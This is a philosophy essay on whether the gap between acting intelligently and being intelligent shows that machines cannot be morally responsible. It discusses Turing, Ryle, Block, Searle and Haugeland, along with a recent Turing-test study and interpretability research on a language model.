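# Acting Intelligently and Being Intelligent: Does the Difference Show That Machines Cannot Be Morally Responsible?

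## The objection and its premises

Philosophers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether a machine can be morally responsible for what it does. A common answer is that it cannot, because it only acts intelligently, without having whatever lies behind the same behaviour in a human being. Some people who give this answer also conclude that machines do not count morally at all.

Suppose a bank's loan-screening program turns down a nurse with a steady income because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Her brother is furious with the program. A friend tells him that blaming it is as silly as blaming the envelope the refusal came in, because the program only behaves as if it were intelligent. Both the refusal and the anger are realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists racial bias in judging loan applicants' creditworthiness among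 striking cases of machine bias. Hardly anyone blames a gun for a shooting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* calls blaming a computer "just plausible enough to tempt us". The computer is often the nearest cause of the harm, people readily credit it with intentions, and it may be doing a job once done by someone who had to answer for the results.

The friend's reply sounds like a single thought. Written out in full, it is an argument with three premises, and the friend may not even hold the last of them:

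1. Machines act intelligently, but they are not intelligent as humans are. (The gap premise.)
2. Only a being that is intelligent as humans are can be morally responsible. (The responsibility premise.)
3. So machines cannot be morally responsible. (From 1 and 2.)
4. What cannot be morally responsible has no moral standing. (The standing premise.)
5. So machines have no moral standing. (From 3 and 4.)

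In step 1, acting intelligently means behaving in a way that would count as intelligent in a human, whatever happens internally. Being intelligent means having whatever makes such behaviour genuinely intelligent, and critics disagree about what that is.

The conclusion about blame (step 3) depends only on the gap premise and the responsibility premise. The conclusion about standing also depends on the standing premise, so it is more open to objection, and a reader can reject it while still accepting step 3.

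Each premise can also be false while the other two are true. If engineers built a machine with a mind like ours, the gap premise would be false of that machine, but the other two could still be true. Even if the loan program has nothing resembling human intelligence, responsibility might require something else that a machine could have, such as an ability to recognise reasons and act on them. In that case, the responsibility premise would be false and the gap premise would still be true. A newborn baby can be wronged but can't sensibly be blamed for anything, so it looks like a counterexample to the standing premise but not to the other two.

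Refuting a premise of this objection does not show that machines can be morally responsible. The responsibility premise makes intelligence a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so a machine as intelligent as a human might still fail to be responsible for some other reason. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly separates free will from moral responsibility. It defines free will as a capacity for intentional agency, for choice between alternatives and for causal control over the resulting actions, and it treats whether something has that capacity as a descriptive question and moral responsibility as a normative one. Great apes plausibly have this capacity, but people generally take non-human animals to lack the powers that moral responsibility requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes.

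If the gap premise applies only to today's machines, it supports a conclusion only about them. To conclude that machines cannot be morally responsible, a critic has to show that no machine anyone could ever build would be intelligent as humans are, which is much harder. A critic can easily argue for the claim about today's machines and then assert the general conclusion.

### Agents, patients and kinds of responsibility

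A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong and, on most accounts, one that others can hold responsible for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Such a being has moral standing, which means that it counts morally for its own sake. Smashing a bank's computer wrongs the bank. If the computer had moral standing, smashing it would wrong the computer too. An ordinary adult is both an agent and a patient, while a baby is only a patient.

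To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for what one did. People do blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide up fault, reviews experiments in which participants ascribed wrongness, blame and even culpable mental states to AI systems. In one of them, participants blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot roughly equally. The driving studies it cites had mixed results. One found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both drivers erred, while another found more blame for automated drivers. But even uniform results would only show whom people blame, so they couldn't settle the friend's complaint that the brother's blame is misplaced.

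"Responsible" has several uses, and the objection concerns only one. When the bank's manager calls the program "responsible for screening applications", she is describing its job. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this role-responsibility. A program can have a job whether or not it can deserve blame for doing it badly.

To be causally responsible for something is to have brought it about. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a faulty gasket is responsible for a car's breaking down, but nobody blames the gasket. The loan program is responsible for the refusal in this sense, and the friend need not deny it. People, too, can cause harm without being to blame for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused the explosion, but if she had no reason to expect one, it is doubtful that she is to blame.

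Legal responsibility is liability under the law, either to punishment or to paying for damage. It often overlaps with moral responsibility, as it does for murder, but not always. The law sets a minimum age for punishment, whereas a moral judgement would depend on the particular child. Under strict liability, a person can be liable for a harm she could not have prevented. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the same article on responsibility, describes a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he owes the owner something, and they can think so without blaming him. So a court could order the bank to compensate the nurse without first deciding whether the program, or anybody else, deserved blame.

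Moral responsibility may come in more than one form. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, David Shoemaker (2011) distinguishes the three conceptions named in the title. Gary Watson had already distinguished the first and last. The differences are easiest to see if a human loan officer replaces the program. An action is attributable to someone when it reflects her character. If the officer turns the nurse down out of snobbery, it is fair to call the officer a snob. Someone is answerable when others can ask for the reasons behind her judgement, as when the nurse asks why the neighbourhood outweighed the salary. Someone is accountable when others can demand a certain regard from her and hold it against her if she withholds it. The nurse can resent the officer's contempt and expect an apology.

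An agent may be responsible in one of these senses and not in another, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains in its review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. So "you can't hold it responsible" might be true of one form and false of another. Answerability is the form that a machine most nearly appears to have, because a program can print grounds for a refusal, though it is a separate question whether printing grounds amounts to giving reasons. It is harder to see what value an apology from a machine would have. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is about the people who direct AI agents, clearly distinguishes answerability from blame. On its account, others can first demand an answer from the person. The answer may be a justification, which shows that the conduct was not faulty, or an excuse, which admits the fault but gives grounds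 for not blaming the person. The person becomes open to blame only if both fail.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects Shoemaker's division of moral responsibility into three kinds and defends a unified account. If Smith is right, a machine cannot have one kind of responsibility and lack another, so the objection can be judged once rather than separately for each kind. Philosophers also use the word "answerability" for several different views.

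### How a question about minds became a question about blame

The gap premise has a close relative in the textbooks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter from an older edition of their textbook on AI, define weak AI as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent. Strong AI is the hypothesis that machines that do so are actually thinking, not just simulating thought. Someone who holds the gap premise usually accepts weak AI and rejects strong AI. (Other writers use the words differently. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the ethics of AI, a weak system is one that can do only a single kind of task, such as playing chess. That is a point about range, and it leaves open whether any thinking is going on.)

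According to Russell and Norvig, most AI researchers take weak AI for granted and do not care about strong AI. As long as the program works, they do not mind whether others call it real intelligence or a simulation. This attitude is sensible for the bank's engineers, but it does not help the brother, who wants to know whether his anger has an appropriate target.

There is also no general rule for when an artificial thing counts as the real thing. Russell and Norvig point out that artificial urea is urea because it has the right physical properties, while an artificial Picasso is not a Picasso, no matter what it looks like, because it has the wrong origin. No convention exists yet for artificial minds, so people fall back on their intuitions. On the gap premise, intelligence is in some way more like the Picasso than the urea, because matching the outward behaviour is not enough.

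The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a historical reason why the difference between acting intelligently and being intelligent would matter to blame. In European and other traditions, moral and legal standing (a phrase it applies to both agents and patients) has depended on states of mind as well as outward deeds. Two loan officers might send the nurse the same letter, one because he misread a figure and the other because he despises people from her street. Most people would judge the two men very differently. If blame depends on what was going on inside the one who acted, then a doubt about whether anything is going on inside a machine is also a doubt about whether anyone can blame it. This is how Alan Turing's question of whether a machine can think came to bear on moral responsibility.

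The same article, however, treats more than one inward state as morally relevant. It holds that only rational individuals are moral agents or can suffer harms such as betrayal, while only sentient individuals, those that feel, can suffer pain. This creates a difficulty for the standing premise, because a creature that felt pain but could not reason would not be a moral agent, yet others could still wrong it by hurting it. The article also distinguishes whether machines can think at all from whether they can reach the human level. The gap premise blurs this distinction, since a machine might think in a way quite foreign to us and still not be intelligent "as humans are".

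Present-day critics do not agree on what is missing either. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), finds two broad positions on whether AI could be a moral agent. One is that an AI system could in principle have the necessary capacities if its functional organisation were complex enough. The other, sceptical position is that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality (the property of being about something) or the ability to act for reasons and not merely in accordance with them. A critic could make any one of these objections without the others.

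"Being intelligent" has at least four readings. It can mean having the right inner process, which would exclude a machine that reached the same answers by looking them up in an enormous table. It can mean understanding what words and symbols mean. The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program is enough for this. It can mean being conscious, that is, having experiences that feel like something. Or it can mean only being like human intelligence, in which case a machine could fail to qualify just by being different.

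A critic must use the same reading in steps 1 and 2, or the argument is invalid. If the friend means that the loan program is not conscious, step 1 is easy to accept, but step 2 then means that only a conscious being can be responsible, which needs its own argument. If he means that the program's intelligence is unlike a human's, step 1 is almost undeniable, but step 2 then means that nothing can be responsible unless it thinks the way humans do. That would excuse an intelligent alien for anything it did to us, no matter how well it understood what it was doing.

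## Whether being intelligent is more than acting intelligently

If being intelligent were only a matter of acting intelligently, no machine could act intelligently without being intelligent, and the gap premise would be false. Some philosophers have come close to this view. Others have imagined machines that behave just as an intelligent being would but, they argue, have no intelligence.

### Descartes and Turing on behaviour as a test

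René Descartes thought that animals were machines. In part five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he wrote that nobody could tell a monkey from a machine with the same organs and outward shape, but that two tests would distinguish a human being from a machine copy of one.

One test is flexible speech. Descartes allowed that a machine could utter words, even words that suit what someone does to it. It might ask what you want if you touch it in one place, or cry out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people say to it, as even the dullest people can.

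Descartes's other test is general competence. A machine might do some things better than we do, as a clock keeps time better than a person, but it would eventually fail at something else. The failure would reveal that it had been acting from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes argued that reason is a universal instrument, which people can use in any situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. No machine could in practice have enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life.

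Descartes thought that an immaterial soul does the thinking, and he treated behaviour as evidence of the soul, not as intelligence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes him as treating speech as sufficient for attributing a mind and, "infamously", as necessary too, which implies that animals have no minds. On his view the gap premise would hardly come up, because nobody could build a machine that acted intelligently in all situations. If somebody did, a follower of Descartes would have to either credit the machine with a mind or give up the tests.

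The engineering argument has become less convincing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) pointed out that a single digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. It needs a new program for each job, but no new parts. A shortage of parts therefore doesn't prevent a machine from having general competence, though Turing's point doesn't prove that any program could provide it.

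Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a question about a party game. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in typescript. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

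Turing expected people to object that a machine could pass his test without feeling anything. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man, and each of us can be certain only of our own mind. In practice, people instead adopt what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

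Turing also pointed out that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has only learnt it parrot fashion. In his imaginary example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a winter's day", which also scans, would do as well as "a summer's day". The author answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner brings up Christmas, and the author replies that a winter's day means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep up this kind of conversation.

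Someone could accept all of this and still hold that behaviour is only evidence of thought, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection but not the infection itself. Turing's reply challenges a critic who credits other people with minds because of what they say and do, but refuses to credit a machine that says and does the same. It is less of a challenge to a critic who has other grounds for thinking that people have minds. Human beings have the same kind of brain and the same ancestry, so each of us has some reason besides behaviour to think that others are conscious if we are.

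Turing claimed less than people often suppose. He conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, so failing the imitation game would not prove that it couldn't think. He also didn't deny that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

### Ryle on intelligent acts, habits and skills

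Gilbert Ryle went further than Turing, arguing in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it is a mistake to look behind an intelligent act for a second, hidden act that makes it intelligent. A clown who trips on purpose makes much the same movements as a clumsy man who trips by accident. The audience applauds the clown's skill at seeming clumsy, not an extra performance inside his head.

Ryle's main argument for this is a regress. Suppose that to do something intelligently, you must first plan how to do it. Planning can also be done well or stupidly, so to plan intelligently you would first have to plan how to plan, and so on, and you could never begin. At some point a person must do something intelligently with no earlier intelligent act behind it, and Ryle saw no reason why the visible performance could not be that point.

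Ryle's regress works against the view that every intelligent act needs an earlier intelligent act, but not against the view that intelligent acts need the right kind of process in the brain. That process needn't be an act that anyone does well or badly, since neurons, for example, don't fire cleverly or stupidly. So the second view is one good way to defend the gap premise against Ryle's argument.

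Ryle also distinguished habits from skills. When someone acts from habit, each performance is a copy of the one before. Recruits pick up habits, such as the movements for shouldering a rifle, by drill. Someone exercising a skill can perform differently each time because of what they learnt from earlier performances. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind tests his footholds, saves his strength and stays ready for a slip. As he crosses, he is still learning how to do it.

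Ryle did not equate intelligence with any single performance. If a stranger hits the bull's-eye once, spectators can't tell whether he is a marksman or just lucky. They need to see more shots, hear how he explains his misses and find out what advice he gives the man next to him. A drunk may make one brilliant move at chess, but spectators will put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules. By the same standard, one clever answer is weak evidence that a machine is intelligent. The machine would have to do well in many different situations and correct itself when it went wrong.

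Ryle wrote that a good clock keeps time and a trained seal performs its tricks without a mistake, but we don't call them intelligent. We keep that word for people who are responsible for what they do, because an intelligent person applies standards to his own conduct and doesn't merely meet them. A loan program that adds up a fixed list of points and compares the total with a cut-off is much like the clock, so the friend who tells the brother not to blame it could agree with Ryle. But Ryle rules out a machine that has the whole range of skills, including self-correction, and still isn't intelligent because something further is missing inside.

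### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

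Block first tried to find the best version of the view he was attacking. Turing's game makes intelligence depend on human judges, who are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone mentioned a father, it replied with a stock question about fathers. It understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" because an intelligent person might be paralysed or playing dumb.

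This definition is hard to argue against. Someone can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but it's much less clear how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, since the pretence itself would seem to require intelligence.

Block's machine is meant to act intelligently without being intelligent. A huge team of programmers lists every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. They record on a tape the strings that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense throughout. To keep the answers consistent, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with those three sentences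 and types out the fourth, and so on for an hour.

The machine always replies sensibly, so by the improved definition it is intelligent. But it only looks things up. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. If it makes a good pun, that is because one of them thought of it and wrote it down.

Nobody could build this machine, because it would need too many strings. A short exchange of 1,000 characters, using an alphabet of 30 symbols, has 30¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine needs only the sensible strings, but even if just one string in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be about 10⁴⁷⁷ of them.

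Block gives a similar figure for an hour-long conversation. He assumes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a conversation uses a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also describes a smaller version that stores a branching tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. This needs much less tape, but still far too much. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters and may type anything, the tree must still provide for 30⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, which is more than 10⁷³⁸.

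Block answers that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent thing with that capacity would be impossible even in principle, like a four-sided triangle. But his machine is possible in principle, so there must be more to intelligence than that capacity.

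He repeats a true story that illustrates the same point on a smaller scale. A man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves into his own game against the other. Once you know this, you no longer think Jones is a genius, although his moves are just as good.

As a repair, Daniel Dennett suggested that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without the explosion of possibilities that makes the table so large. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on how the machine works inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it isn't intelligent. This argument has some merit, since Block admits that a tape recorded last year could not supply an opinion on this week's news, so the programmers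 would have to imitate a castaway or keep updating the tape. But a castaway can be intelligent, so ignorance of the news can't by itself be what makes the machine unintelligent.

Block's case seems strong enough to show that process matters. It gives us very little reason to doubt any actual machine. In a universe with 10⁸⁰ atoms, anything that talks sense for an hour on any subject must be doing something much more economical than looking up whole conversations, and the files that hold today's language models are far too small to contain such a table. So behaviour can be strong evidence of intelligence even if it isn't what intelligence consists in. (It isn't proof. Block suspected that a modest table combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as many bored or distracted people.)

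He also did not specify what the right kind of process would be. He wrote that his machine lacks a certain "richness" and that he wished he could say more about what that was. A critic who wants to use his argument against the loan program therefore has to explain why a program that works the way this one does is not intelligent.

### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued for a bigger gap between acting intelligently and being intelligent. His argument applies to all programs, while Block objected to only one kind. Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer no. Schank's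 program could give the same answer because it had stored information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

Searle tested this claim by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, so Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then pass him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He can follow all the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols.

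The people outside call the first batch a script, which is the background information about restaurants, the second a story, and the third a set of questions. They call the English rules the program and what he hands back answers. With practice and better rules, his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's. They also ask him questions about stories in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good to the people outside, although he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.

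Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He has everything the computer has, including the program, and understands nothing, so the computer doesn't understand anything by virtue of its program either. He argues that better rules would make no difference, because a person could follow those without understanding too. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, as his French is better than his German. But he understands no Chinese at all, and he says the computer's understanding is also zero.

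The man has no idea what the symbols are about, so the argument depends on intentionality. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Your thought that you have run out of milk is about milk whether or not anybody interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. According to Searle, a computer's apparent intentionality is entirely in the minds of the people who program and use it. In the loan program, a number stands for the nurse's income because the bank's staff treat it as her income.

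Not everyone accepts this division. Dennett holds that all intentionality is derived, including ours, and that we attribute beliefs to people and machines alike because it helps us predict what they will do. Other philosophers think that the right causal connection to the world is enough to make a state about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is a picture of him even if someone mistakes it for a picture of someone else. If this causal view is right, a machine's internal states could be about things without anyone interpreting those states.

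#### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in the room doesn't. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, leave the room and do every step in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also accuses the reply of begging the question, because the only reason to think the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and the argument is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

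This answer doesn't rule out two minds in one head. In an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole asks what would happen if the people outside asked personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would describe someone whose history and tastes differ from Searle's. If anyone understands the questions, it is that other person, and we can't infer anything about that person from Searle's ignorance of Chinese.

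Neither the man's failure to understand nor Cole's questions settle whether anything in the room understands. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for Searle than for his critics, because he claimed to have shown that no program could be enough for understanding, while they only need it to be possible that one is.

#### The robot reply

Some critics agree that a computer shut in a room couldn't know what a hamburger is, because people know from having seen and eaten them. They suggest putting the computer in a robot with a camera and working arms and legs, so that it could learn about hamburgers as a child would.

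Searle points out that this already concedes that handling symbols is not enough without a connection to the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more squiggles. He concludes that the robot moves because of its wiring and program, and has no thoughts about anything.

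Jerry Fodor thought this answer was a fallacy. Symbols may well not acquire meaning when a man who can't read them sits between the robot's camera and its legs, but it doesn't follow that no other connection would give them meaning. This objection exposes a gap in Searle's argument, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connection was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example about blame, in which the robot is a giant and smashes up Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his instructions with no idea what is going on. Nobody could find him guilty, because he isn't the agent who did it. This fits Cole's point that the operator's mind is the wrong place to look. But it doesn't show that some other agent is guilty, since a runaway train could do similar damage with nobody on board to blame.

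#### The other-minds reply

The last of these replies is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson. Your only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behavior, and a computer could in principle behave the same way. So if you credit other people with understanding, you must also credit the computer with it.

Searle dismisses this quickly. He is asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them. He argues that it can't be just running a program and giving the right answers, because the man in the room does both without understanding. When he discusses animals, he also describes our evidence for minds. We credit dogs and apes with thoughts partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are. He says we would naturally do the same for a robot that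 behaved just like a person, until we found out that a program explained everything it did.

He is right that what understanding is and how we detect it are different questions. But his last step looks weak, because knowing how something works needn't be a reason to deny that it understands. If you could watch a brain at work, you would see cells releasing chemicals, which are as meaningless in themselves as the squiggles in the room, yet brains somehow produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry. If a creature could behave exactly as we do without understanding anything, natural selection could never have favoured those who understand over those who don't. It would be odd if something so central to our lives had made no difference to how our ancestors fared.

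### Artificial diamonds and fake ones

Machine intelligence could be artificial and still be real. John Haugeland made this point in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) by comparing simulated and synthetic diamonds, both of which people make. A simulated diamond is a fake made of glass or something similar. Synthetic diamonds are made in a laboratory, but they are real diamonds because they are carbon with the same crystal structure as mined ones.

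So the fact that engineers built a machine doesn't show that its intelligence is fake. Searle agrees. He thinks that we are machines ourselves, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would really think. But he denies that a program could supply those powers. Even an exact simulation of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain would not be enough, he argues, since a man could carry out the same simulation by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In Haugeland's terms, Searle thinks that programmed computers have only imitation intelligence, like glass diamonds, but that an artefact could have real intelligence, just as a synthetic diamond is a real diamond.

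The comparison can't settle whether he is right about computers. A jeweller can tell glass from diamond because chemists know what diamond is, but nobody has a comparable account of intelligence. Its origin might also matter, as a painting's does in Russell and Norvig's Picasso example. Fred Dretske thought mental states were like money in this respect. A perfect copy of a banknote is still counterfeit because it has the wrong history, and he thought a machine's state could likewise match one of ours without being a real belief. But he also thought learning could supply the right kind of history, which seems to allow that machines that learn could have real beliefs.

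### Which kind of intelligence the arguments support

If "being intelligent" means having the right inner process, Block gives the gap premise its best support. He shows that one kind of process does not make a machine intelligent, however well the machine behaves. His argument does not rule out intelligence in a machine that works in some other way.

If being intelligent means understanding what symbols mean, Searle's Chinese room argument supports the view that it is more than acting intelligently. The argument applies to every program, but it depends on the assumption that if the man in the room doesn't understand the symbols, nothing there does.

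The case that intelligence requires consciousness is weaker than its popularity suggests. Jefferson insisted that thinking requires feeling but gave no argument for it. Searle said in 2010 that the Chinese Room shows that a program isn't enough for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument was about understanding and doesn't directly support this claim. One could hold that a program creates understanding without creating any experience.

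None of these arguments supports the idea that being intelligent means thinking as humans do. Block imagines Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours, but with whom we trade and swap films and academic papers. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. Searle allows that Martians might have real thoughts with brains made of different stuff, and Turing allows for thinking very different from a man's. A critic who says that the loan program can't be intelligent because it doesn't think like us therefore needs a different argument.

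## What tests of current AI systems show about the difference

A machine's failure on a test is evidence that it acts intelligently without being intelligent only if the failure reveals how the machine produces its successes. A silly answer from a chatbot, by itself, shows only that the chatbot failed to act intelligently. More good behaviour doesn't help the critic either, because both sides already agree that the machine behaves well. Suppose a boy recites the nine times table perfectly but can't say what seven nines are without starting again from one nine. His teacher learns from this failure something about how he produces the recitation.

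The critic can also look inside the machine. Block could say exactly how his table machine worked because he had made it up, but nobody designed the inner workings of a large language model in that way. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and researchers then have to find out what the numbers do.

### A Turing test with modern chatbots

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tried Turing's game on recent programs. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human, and after five minutes the interrogator had to decide which one was human. The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to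 take part in research. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

Three of the programs were large language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1. The fourth was ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 each played in two versions. The plain version had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with some background about the game and recent news. The persona version also had instructions to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

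The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human. Someone guessing at random would do so half the time.

| Program | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | – |
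| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | – |

With its persona, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games overall, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the people it played against. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, and against GPT-4.5 they were right 27 per cent of the time. Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen also ran fifteen-minute games with 205 other people, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 scored only marginally above chance, but interrogators still couldn't reliably pick out the human.

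These results count heavily against Descartes's prediction that no machine could arrange words to suit whatever people say to it. They are much less informative about intelligence. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a machine at all, and they usually could. But ELIZA beat a real person in 23 per cent of its five-minute games, while GPT-4o won 21 per cent, and the plain version of GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Some people chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. GPT-4o can write a working computer program or explain a tax form, and ELIZA can do neither, so the test doesn't measure even the outward kind of intelligence very well.

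Interrogators mostly did not look for intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's style of writing. One reason associated with correct verdicts was that the witness had not known something, since a modern chatbot can be recognised by how much it knows. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures human-likeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person.

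They also argue that a program can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the real people it's compared with. This doesn't follow, since if interrogators judge by style, style might be enough to beat a person who types stiffly. The study didn't test expert interrogators or people playing for money, who might do better.

### Tracing what happens inside a model

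In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the process behind the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024.

A language model passes text through layers of artificial neurons. A single neuron typically takes part in many unrelated tasks, so researchers learn little by watching one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a stand-in for the model that replaces those neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers labelled each feature by reading the passages that activated it, then mapped which features drove which others on a given prompt. Because the map describes the stand-in, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppressed or boosted the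 corresponding activity in the real model and checked whether its output changed as the map predicted.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have worked this out in steps or recalled a stored phrase. The map showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model did take two steps, although a shortcut ran alongside them.

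In another case the model had to complete a rhyming couplet. The opening line ended in "grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, which suggests that the model, though it produces one word at a time, considered possible rhymes before writing the line. When the researchers suppressed those features at the line break and boosted one for "green", the likely final word changed. The same intervention at other points had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

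Block's table machine stores each conversation whole, so it has no separate representation of Texas to replace, and its entries about Dallas and Oakland share no working part that could be exchanged. The swap is therefore direct evidence that this model isn't looking up the answer. A critic who still thinks the process is of the wrong kind has to say what is missing from a system that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

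Searle would probably not be persuaded, because a feature is a pattern of numbers that the researchers chose to call "Texas", and the man in his Chinese room could do the same arithmetic without having heard of the place. The label isn't arbitrary, though, since the pattern responds to mentions of Texas, and replacing it changes the answer as substituting another place for Texas should. This is some of the evidence one would look for if the right causal connections are enough to make an internal state about something, but if they aren't enough, tracing more of them won't settle the question.

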